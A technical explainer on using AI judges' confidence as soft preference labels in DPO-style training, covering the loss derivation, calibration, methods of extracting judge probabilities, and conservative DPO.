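# Judge confidence as soft preference labels in offline preference optimization

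## Hard labels, soft labels and the DPO loss

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Developers collect two responses to a prompt and label which one is better. After training on many such pairs, the model should produce more responses like the preferred ones. Developers use comparisons because people can usually choose between two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Human raters supplied the early labels, but now developers often give the prompt and both responses to another language model to judge. Such a model is usually called an AI judge, though Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, call it an autorater. Developers can also use a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and label the higher-scoring response as better.

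Training is offline when the set of pairs stays fixed. The model being trained, called the policy and written π_θ, produces no new responses for the judge to compare. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, keeps sampling new responses from the policy and scoring them with a reward model, which takes more computation and engineering. An offline method can use only what the dataset records, which for most datasets is one bit per pair. This bit is a hard label, a verdict with no strength attached. A soft label, written p̂, is an estimate of the probability that the first response beats the second. Judges can supply soft labels with little extra computation, but whether discarding them is wasteful depends on what the number means and how the training loss uses it.

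### From rewards to a loss

Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.7, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9, and the probability approaches 1 only as the gap grows without limit. The model is an assumption that real preferences violate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to raters who want different things.

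RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between the policy and a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

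Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. The idea of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, was to solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the implicit margin,

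m = β log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)),

and σ(m) is the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to a win for the first response. Put the winner first, take the negative log-likelihood, and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m). The training run needs no separate reward model and no sampling.

Here the margin m always includes β. Rafailov and colleagues also fold β into the implicit reward, as does *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) instead define the margin as a difference of log-ratios and multiply it by β afterwards. At β = 0.1, margins under the two conventions differ by a factor of ten, which matters when a method compares the margin with an external number,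 such as a reward model's score gap.

The margin measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive while the policy still favors the losing response. Suppose the reference model gives the losing response 100 times the probability of the winner, and training cuts that factor to 10. With β = 0.1, the margin is now +0.23 and the loss has fallen, but the policy still favors the loser ten to one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this as training toward a negative target margin. The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent the exact solution's probabilities. When it cannot, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO finds the nearest reward function that the policy can express, weighting nearness by how often each pair occurs in the data. The resulting policy can reverse preferences or earn a lower average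 reward than the model it started from.

### Why a hard label has no finite optimum

The loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)). It is 0.69 when the policy still matches the reference model (m = 0), 0.13 at m = 2, 0.02 at m = 4 and 0.0003 at m = 8. It keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. The size of its slope, 1 − σ(m), shrinks but stays positive, so a gradient step on that pair alone always raises m.

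Now take two pairs. In one, 51 of 100 people would choose the first response; in the other, 99 would. A single rater labels each pair, and both times the first response wins. The two losses are identical functions of m, and both fall forever. Had the dataset held the full distribution of opinion, with a share p choosing the first response, the expected loss would have been

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

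which has its minimum where σ(m) = p. That puts the best margin at 0.04 for the close call and 4.6 for the clear win. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, a finite optimal reward exists whenever the true preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. DPO's trouble therefore comes from the data it usually gets. HelpSteer2, a public set of human-rated pairs, has 6,766 usable training comparisons spread over 6,765 prompts in the version Khorasani and colleagues prepared. With one label per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1.

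Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first made this argument, in terms of the KL penalty. If one response always beats another, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore stops keeping the policy near the reference model when preferences look certain. A true preference of 0.8 can look certain in a small sample, since three independent raters all pick the favorite about half the time. In a toy experiment with three responses, where each pair was compared once and the results formed a consistent ranking, DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength tested. Azar and colleagues add that RLHF suffers less in practice because its reward model underfits, which keeps its reward gaps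 finite, while DPO has no reward model and so lacks this protection.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every global optimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite margin on every pair. The policy must reduce the probability of every losing response to zero, but each winning response needs only a probability above zero. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the training set.

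The loss can fall even as the winner becomes less likely. Suppose the winner and loser both start with a probability of one in a thousand, and training lowers the winner to one in a million and the loser to one in a trillion. At β = 0.1, the margin is now 1.38 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.22, although the policy is a thousand times less likely to produce the winner. Changing β affects how fast this happens but not the end point. Fisch and colleagues also analyze a simple policy that only counts words. There, gradient descent steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability and shifts probability toward strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser. The decline is fastest when the two responses are similar, which is presumably also when close calls are common.

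The assumption of separate parameters is extreme. In practice, networks share parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit each other's effect. Training is also finite. One of the setups in Khorasani and colleagues ran for 150 updates of 128 pairs, about half of one pass through the data. But the learning rate and the number of steps then determine where the margins stop, and the label does nothing to make the margin for a close call stop growing earlier than the margin for a clear win.

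A finite optimum alone would not distinguish close calls from clear wins. IPO, the remedy that Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the log loss with a squared loss that pulls the log-ratio difference, without the β factor, toward 1/(2β), which is equivalent to pulling m toward 0.5. This target is finite but the same for every pair, so telling close calls from clear wins requires information beyond the verdict. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* prints the IPO loss with β already inside the margin but keeps 1/(2β) as the target, which, read literally, would make the target m = 5 at β = 0.1.

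### What "0.7" can mean

If a judge reports 0.7 for the first of two responses, the number could be the share of relevant people who prefer that response, the probability that the judge's verdict is correct, or a measure of how much better the first response is than the second.

If a label of 0.7 is read as a share of people, seven in ten would pick the first response, and the other three are not mistaken. Li and colleagues define their target this way, as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response. Azar and colleagues also attribute the randomness to the choice of person.

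On an arithmetic question where one response has the right answer, 0.7 must instead mean the probability that the judge picked that response. The pair's flip rate ε, the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the true preference, is then 0.3. This interpretation fits any task where the judge's pick can be compared with a recorded truth. For example, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) estimates the probability that the judge's pick agrees with the human's.

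On the last reading, the first response is better by 0.7 points on some scale. The size of a preference differs from how many people share it, since everyone may agree that one answer is slightly better. HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, provides evidence of this. Its raters mark each preference with a strength from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues set one rater aside, kept the pairs on which all the others preferred the same response, and checked whether the remaining rater preferred it too. That rater agreed 96% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and always agreed when it was higher. Selecting near-unanimous pairs inflates both figures, but a strength of 1 out of 3 clearly does not mean that the chance of agreement is one in three, or even close to 50%.

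The Bradley-Terry model ties the size of a reward gap to a probability only once the scale is fixed. If choices on a prompt are noisy, the model becomes σ((r₁ − r₂)/q), where q is the amount of noise, and doubling both the reward gap and q leaves every probability unchanged. A probability of 0.7 therefore fits a large difference on a confusing prompt just as well as a small difference on a clear one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the same link to simulate careless raters, with the chance of a correct label set to the sigmoid of the score gap times a constant. A constant of zero gives random labels, and a very large one gives perfect labels. The constant is an assumption about the raters and cannot be inferred from a score gap alone.

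Divided preferences and labeling errors can also produce the same recorded frequency. If a share p of people prefers the first response and labels flip with probability ε, the recorded frequency is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). A population split 70 to 30 with no flips gives 0.7, and so does a population that unanimously prefers the first response with a flip rate of 0.3. The training target should be 0.7 in the first case and 1 in the second, but relabeling by the same process cannot distinguish them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear instructions as noise to remove, and disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as signal to keep. That is sensible advice, but someone has to apply it task by task, because the recorded frequency p̂ doesn't show what caused the disagreement.

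### Calibration

Whichever meaning applies, a stated probability is useful only if it matches how often the outcome occurs. A judge is calibrated when, among all pairs to which it gives 0.7, the first response wins seven times in ten. The same applies to vote shares. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of an option with 60% of the votes, which has a 0.6 chance of being correct only if, across all questions with the same split, the option is correct 60% of the time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge calibrated on one distribution of pairs may be miscalibrated on another, including one that developers create by selecting which pairs to label.

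Ten pairs are enough to show the two standard measures.

| Pairs | Stated p̂ | First response won | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts pairs into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in its bin. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which here is (0.85 + 1.20)/10 = 0.205. Lower is better for both.

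A second judge assigns p̂ = 0.7 to all ten pairs. The first response won in seven of them, so this judge's ECE is zero, even though it does not distinguish between the pairs. Its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first judge's. A loss that weights pairs by p̂ would treat all of this judge's pairs the same, which is a reason not to rely on ECE alone. Small samples also distort ECE, because a group of five pairs, for example, cannot have a win frequency of exactly 0.9.

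Real judges vary a great deal in how well calibrated they are. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave the probability that the first response was better for each of 490 pairs. The first response won 76% of the time where these probabilities averaged 0.88, but only 46% where they averaged 0.69. Seven of the eight judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.027 and 0.058 after a fitted constant converted their score gaps to probabilities.

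These figures depend on what counts as the right answer, so the different meanings of 0.7 matter here too. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) scored an ideal predictor that reports the human vote shares on a language-inference dataset with 100 human labels per item. Measured against the majority label, its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. The ideal predictor always picks the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only the majority's share of the votes.

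Calibrating a model to majority labels can make it less calibrated to the labels individual annotators give. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one fitted constant. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority label but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from individual annotators. Li and colleagues train judges to predict shares but compute ECE after reducing each share to its majority. On one of their models, temperature scaling gives a lower ECE than their own training method (0.083 against 0.088) but a higher squared error against the shares (0.084 against 0.076). Squared error is the relevant measure for training a policy on p̂ as a share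 of people.

Methods that bring a judge's confidence into a DPO-style loss differ in the job they give the number.

| Use | What the confidence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sets the value that σ(m) should reach | Conservative DPO (cDPO) |
| Noise correction | Supplies a flip rate ε, which the loss uses to cancel the average effect of reversed labels | Robust DPO (rDPO) |
| Weight | Scales a pair's influence, down to none at p̂ = 0.5 | Geometric-averaged DPO (GDPO) |
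| Regression value | Gives a score gap that m should equal | Reward distillation |
| Offset | Shifts the margin by a score gap, while the hard label still sets the direction | DPO with an offset |

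## How a judge's confidence is turned into a probability

To use any of these losses, a developer has to get a probability from the judge. The method that takes the least compute is to read it from the judge's output distribution. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities over its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for A or B, the probabilities at the answer's position therefore already express a graded preference. The developer adds up the probability of every token that means A, does the same for B, and divides the sum for A by the total of both.

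Suppose the token "A" has probability 0.50 and "A" with a space in front has 0.10, while the same two forms of B have 0.10 each. The remaining 0.20 belongs to unrelated tokens and is excluded, so p̂ = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. A script that looks up only the bare letters would get 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies this method to yes-or-no verdicts and also examines a commercial API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. When no form of B is on that list, the sum for B is zero and p̂ becomes 1, which is a hard label. The method takes almost no computation beyond producing the verdict, but it needs access to the token probabilities.

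Labels of this kind are older than DPO. *Constitutional AI* (2022) gave a language model each comparison as a multiple-choice question and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) did the same, but averaged over both orders of the responses to reduce position bias. Both projects trained a separate reward model on the soft labels and then ran reinforcement learning. Later work used soft AI labels in offline losses; for instance, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* got them from Google's PaLM 2-L.

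### When the reasoning settles the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time they reach the verdict token. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which wrote an explanation and then chose one of four fact-checking verdicts. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never less than 0.99998. Yet when a second provider ran the same model on the same prompts, 22% of the verdicts changed. Constraining the judge to a single letter did not help, because the next most likely tokens were mainly punctuation marks and word fragments, and the other verdict letters had probabilities below one in ten billion. The task was fact-checking, but a judge that reasons before choosing A or B should show the same pattern.

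*Constitutional AI* reported a version of this problem in 2022. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, the project clamped its probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, because without the clamp the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The clamp limits how much any one label can affect training, but it can't restore the lost information, since 0.65 and 0.999 both become 0.6.

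Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that reasoning can collapse the spread of a judge's distribution and often makes its judgments worse. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that many judges became less consistent when told to answer without any rationale. On the harder comparisons, the weaker models' consistency fell most, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. A developer with a weak judge may therefore have to choose between better verdicts and more informative probabilities.

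A loss that allows for errors in p̂ may not correct a saturated label. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trains against the worst-case probability within √(ρ p̂(1 − p̂)) of the judge's, where ρ is a hyperparameter. With ρ = 0.1, the allowance is 0.145 either way at p̂ = 0.7 but only 0.001 at p̂ = 0.99999, so the loss barely corrects for a judge that is wrongly certain.

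### Sampled verdicts and stated confidence

Running the judge several times recovers some of the lost spread. Its overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the explanations it might have written. A single explanation supplies one term of that average, usually close to 0 or 1. So the developer runs the judge M times and takes

p̂ = (runs that chose the first response) / M.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) both used ten runs, which takes about ten times as much compute as one verdict and gives only a coarse estimate. A judge that would choose the first response 70% of the time gives it five or fewer votes in about 15% of such batches. If the underlying rate is 90%, all ten runs agree about a third of the time. When they do, p̂ = 1 and the loss again has no finite optimum.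 Adding one imaginary vote for each side avoids this by turning ten out of ten into 11/12, or about 0.92.

Both studies also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model favor its likelier tokens. For a judge that answers without reasoning, this alone turns an underlying probability of 0.70 into an expected vote share of 0.77. Sampling such a judge is unnecessary if its token probabilities are available, because the vote share at temperature 1 only estimates those probabilities.

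The developer can also ask the judge for a number, which works through any API and adds a few tokens to the answer. If the judge reports confidence c in its verdict, p̂ is c when the first response, A, won and 1 − c when the second did. Asking directly for the probability that A is better avoids this conversion. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared probabilities stated in this way with token probabilities on the same 490 pairs. Over five bins, the average gap between the judge's probability and the observed frequency was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Where they averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time, and where they averaged 0.03, A still won 31%.

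### Score gaps from a reward model

A reward model scores each response separately, so it needs one pass per response and has no order to be biased by. The sigmoid then turns the gap between the two scores into a probability:

p̂ = σ(a · (s₁ − s₂)).

A score gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 at a = 1 and 0.73 at a = 0.5. The usual choice is a = 1 because the Bradley-Terry loss trained the model that way. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the sigmoid by assuming that score differences follow a logistic distribution, which may not hold on new data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that a single score has no probabilistic meaning, since adding 10 to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. It recommends a separate calibration step for any use that needs real probabilities.

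*WildReward* (2026) takes that step by fitting a slope a and an offset b on half of a benchmark and measuring ECE on the other half. For a soft label, b must be zero, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap and should turn p̂ into 1 − p̂. An offset makes sense when the sigmoid predicts whether the higher-scoring response is really better, because the gap is then always positive.

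Developers can also ask an ordinary language model for scores, but these tend to be coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 rated responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs, its separate ratings tied 60% of the time, while direct comparison tied 4% of the time. Any sigmoid turns a tie into p̂ = 0.5, which misses preferences that direct comparison can often recover. On 3,662 pairs with tied ratings but different reference scores, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner, and that winner was correct 78.5% of the time.

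### Several judges

Agreement among different judges gives another estimate, but it requires one call per judge. The simplest measure is the share of judges that chose the first response, which gives good and bad judges equal weight. If a small labelled set shows that judge k is right with probability a_k, and the judges err independently, each vote for the first response should add log(a_k/(1 − a_k)) to the log-odds of p̂, and each vote for the second should subtract it. The log-odds of p̂ is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), the inverse of the sigmoid. Suppose a judge that is right 90% of the time picks the first response, and two that are right 60% of the time pick the second. The vote share is 0.33, but the weighted odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so p̂ is 0.80.

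Under this formula, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because its weight is negative and reverses its vote. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used this principle to test whether weak judges are worth keeping. After the same recalibration, a panel of all 174 reward models had a log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the right answer) of 0.006 on RewardBench 2, against 0.013 for the five most accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs with objectively correct answers, the log loss was 0.016 for all 38 judges and 0.019 for the five most accurate. A log loss of 0.016 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.98 on the right answer, which is surprising on a benchmark where the best of 14 single judges tested by Tian and colleagues was right 77% of the time. The comparison between the panels is probably more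 informative than the absolute log losses.

The weak point of a panel is the assumption that its judges err independently. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini picked a side on 27 claims whose evidence was labeled conflicting in the dataset, and all three models agreed on 14 of them. Averaging the judges' probabilities is also a problem because one judge's 0.9 may mean the same as another's 0.7. *Who can we trust?* (2026) includes a baseline that corrects each judge separately against human judgments before combining them.

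In 2025, Jung and colleagues proposed a cheaper panel in which one model plays several annotators. As *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each simulated annotator sees its own handful of example preferences, and the developer averages the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4 as the judge, Jin, Tao and colleagues found that human agreement did not always rise with this method's confidence.

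### Swapping the order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Randomizing the order of each pair stops the bias from favoring one side across the dataset, but each label still contains it. *HRLAIF* (2024) includes bias removal in its basic labelling procedure. The usual method is to run the judge on both orders and express both results as probabilities for the same response.

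If a judge gives a response a probability of 0.9 when it is shown first and 0.5 when it is shown second, the average probability is 0.70. Averaging the log-odds gives (2.20 + 0)/2 = 1.10, which the sigmoid converts to 0.75. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, the two readings are the true preference plus and minus that amount, so averaging the log-odds cancels the bias exactly. Averaging the probabilities gives the chance that the response wins when the order is random, which a strong position bias pulls toward 0.5.

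Averaging log-odds is risky when the judge's token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the judge gives a response a 0.99999 probability of being better in one order and 0.2 in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.60, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.99. Log-odds averaging hides the judge's contradiction because one reading is so extreme. Both methods give 0.5 for a judge that gives 0.5 twice and for one that gives 0.9 and then 0.1, so developers need both readings to tell these cases apart.

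*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's probabilities from the two orders in which a pair of responses can be shown. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark, this lowered ECE from 0.239 to 0.143, compared with 0.193 from checking only whether the two verdicts agreed. Some of the improvement must come from pulling overconfident numbers toward 0.5, but the averaged confidence also separated right from wrong verdicts better. The method doubles the number of judge calls, but a developer who is already sampling several verdicts per pair can run half of them in each order with no extra calls.

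Swapping the answer order can also lower accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging over both orders raised mean accuracy from 0.577 to 0.625, with gains on seven benchmarks. On the eighth, LLMBar, whose pairs make the worse answer look better on the surface, accuracy fell from 0.483 to 0.456. The judges preferred longer answers there, and their position bias had partly masked that error.

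### How well calibrated judges are

The table gives ECE for six judges from three studies. Here ECE measures the gap between the judge's confidence in its verdict and how often the verdict matched the benchmark's label. The PPE rows use the part of PPE that records human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Judge | Pairs | Tokens, one order | Tokens, both orders | Ten sampled verdicts | Stated confidence | Source |
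|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.239 | 0.143 | – | 0.146 | Badshah and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 0.185 | 0.145 | – | 0.096 | Badshah and colleagues |
| Llama 70B | PPE preferences | – | – | 0.223 | 0.121 | Radharapu and colleagues |
| Qwen 32B | PPE preferences | – | – | 0.065 | 0.194 | Radharapu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 0.451 | – | 0.471 | 0.393 | Tian and colleagues |
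| Mistral-Nemo | JudgeBench | 0.646 | – | 0.689 | 0.742 | Tian and colleagues |

No method is best in every case. Sampling does much better than stated confidence for Qwen 32B and much worse for Llama 70B on the same kind of data. The judges in the table are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE in its row, but it does little to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. Badshah and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, stated confidence scored 0.484, token probabilities 0.741 and the average over both orders 0.744. Stated confidence stayed between 0.45 and 0.51 on every benchmark and model in their main comparison, so a loss that used it to weight pairs would be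 weighting them more or less at random. Simulated annotators did better but still fell short of order averaging, scoring 0.600 against 0.777 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench.

The results of Tian and colleagues suggest why. They asked 14 models for verdicts and confidence on JudgeBench. ECE ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B, which was right 77% of the time, to 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo, which was right 20% of the time. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.86 and 0.95, as one would expect if judges state about 90% confidence regardless of their accuracy. Accuracy of 20% on a two-way choice is far worse than guessing, so the scoring presumably counts some unusable or inconsistent verdicts as errors, which would also raise ECE.

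A judge that always states about 90% will also look well calibrated on easy pairs. On RewardBench, where judges are usually right, Radharapu and colleagues measured a stated-confidence ECE of 0.078 or less on all six of their dense models. Badshah and colleagues dropped ties before measuring anything, as benchmarks of this kind often do, so their figures describe pairs with a clear human winner. Soft labels matter most on close calls.

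### Recalibrating on human labels

Since raw confidence is this unreliable, developers often correct it with a set of human-labelled pairs. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number T:

p̂_new = σ(log(p̂/(1 − p̂))/T).

At T = 2, the odds are replaced by their square root. A probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 0.81, or about 4.4 to 1, and 0.7 becomes 0.60. The method needs few labels because T is the only number to fit. But 0.5 always stays at 0.5, and no value of T can move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

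The stated probabilities in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* need that kind of correction. From the lowest bin to the highest, they averaged 0.17, 0.29, 0.43, 0.69 and 0.88, while response A won 12%, 41%, 53%, 46% and 76% of the time. Isotonic regression handles this better because it fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the observed frequencies, merging neighboring bins that are out of order. Here it would merge the third and fourth bins, giving both about 0.50 if they hold equal numbers of pairs, and leave the others at their observed frequencies. It needs more labels because it estimates each step separately. If response A won every pair in the top step, that step's probability becomes exactly 1, so a limit such as 0.99 is worth adding.

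Neither method can improve a bad judge's choices. Temperature scaling keeps the pairs in the same order of confidence, and isotonic regression can only add ties. A fit can also achieve a low ECE by giving nearly every item the same probability. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) reports this for language models rating texts, a different task from comparing pairs. For the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a fitted slope and offset cut ECE from 0.389 to 0.026, with most outputs close to the average accuracy. Wang, Deng and Yang prefer temperature scaling because it keeps more of the spread, but in their table it has an ECE of 0.283 and a Brier score of 0.250, against 0.026 and 0.157 for the slope and offset. This is probably because most of the model's ratings were wrong, and temperature scaling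 can lower confidence only as far as 0.5. A constant 0.5 has a Brier score of exactly 0.25.

A probe is a small model that reads the judge's activations, the values its internal layers compute. These contain more information than the judge's stated confidence. The probes of Radharapu and colleagues are linear, read the activations at the last token, and learn to predict whether the verdict is right by minimizing the Brier score. For Llama 70B on PPE preferences, they reduced ECE to 0.047, from 0.121 for stated confidence, using about a tenth of the compute of ten samples. The training data came from PPE, which has about 10,000 preference pairs and 13,000 pairs with a correct answer. The probes transferred unevenly to benchmarks they had not been trained on. They beat the other methods for nearly every judge on JudgeBench but were underconfident on RewardBench, with an ECE of 0.145 for Llama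 8B, against 0.038 for stated confidence.

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes to predict which response people preferred, so their probes can overturn the judge's verdict. On LLMBar the probes reached 0.846 accuracy, against 0.456 for the order-averaged verdicts. Much of that came from surface features, since choosing the shorter answer scores 0.799 there. After they removed the influence of length, position and similar features, the probes still reached 0.686. On JudgeBench the probes barely beat order averaging (0.548 against 0.545), and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data they did worse (0.555 against 0.582). A probe needs access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

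### What the labels stand for

Recalibration fits p̂ to human labels, so the meaning of p̂ depends on what those labels record. If 70% of people prefer the first response, labels from one randomly chosen annotator per comparison bring p̂ to about 0.7, while majority votes of a large group bring it close to 1. If the labels mark which response is correct, p̂ becomes the probability that the first response is correct.

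A loss that trains σ(m) toward p̂ would stop increasing the margin at 0.85 with the single-annotator labels, but would keep increasing it almost indefinitely with the majority votes. A loss that corrects for flipped labels needs the probability that the recorded verdict is wrong. If it used the share of annotators who disagree instead, it would treat those three in ten as mistaken and push the policy harder toward the majority's choice. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to reproduce the spread of human ratings, so their output is meant to estimate the share from the start.

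The choice of label changes which extraction method looks best. For Qwen 32B, Radharapu and colleagues found that ten sampled verdicts were better calibrated than stated confidence on human preferences, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.065 versus 0.194. On pairs with a correct answer, stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.108 versus 0.137.

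## Training toward the judge's probability: conservative DPO and label smoothing

The simplest way to use a soft label is to make it the policy's target. Conservative DPO (cDPO) does this with the loss

−p̂ log σ(m) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−m).

This adds two DPO losses, one with the first response as the winner and one with the second, in the proportions p̂ and 1 − p̂. When p̂ = 1 the second term disappears and ordinary DPO remains. The slope of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p̂, so a gradient step moves the pair with a weight of

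p̂ − σ(m).

A positive weight raises the first response's probability relative to the second's, and a negative weight lowers it. The weight is zero when σ(m) = p̂, so the optimum is at m = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), the log-odds of the label.

Because log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m, the same loss equals −log σ(m) + (1 − p̂)m, which is the DPO loss plus a penalty of 1 − p̂ per unit of margin. The DPO term pushes the margin up less strongly as the margin grows, while the penalty pushes it down with constant strength, so the two eventually balance. The table shows where they balance at β = 0.1. Its fourth column gives the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the first response over the second.

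| p̂ | Target m | Log-ratio gap (m/β) | Change in odds | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1 million | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 6 trillion | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 1 (hard label) | none | none | none | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The pair with p̂ = 0.55 starts with a tenth of the weight that a hard label would give it. Its margin can still grow large because other pairs train the same parameters. If they raise it to m = 1, the policy's preference probability is 0.73, which is above the judge's 0.55, so the weight becomes −0.18 and training lowers the margin. A hard label would still raise the margin, with a weight of 0.27.

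Small changes to each token's probability can change the odds by a factor of a million because a response has many tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the first by about 3.5% and lower the probability of each token in the second by as much.

The margin m measures change from the reference model and includes the factor β, so a policy that reaches the target σ(m) = 0.8 need not produce the first response four times as often as the second. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the policy favors the first by about a million to one at β = 0.1, and by four to one only at β = 1. So even when p̂ accurately reflects the share of people who prefer the first response, cDPO does not normally train a policy to produce the two responses in that proportion.

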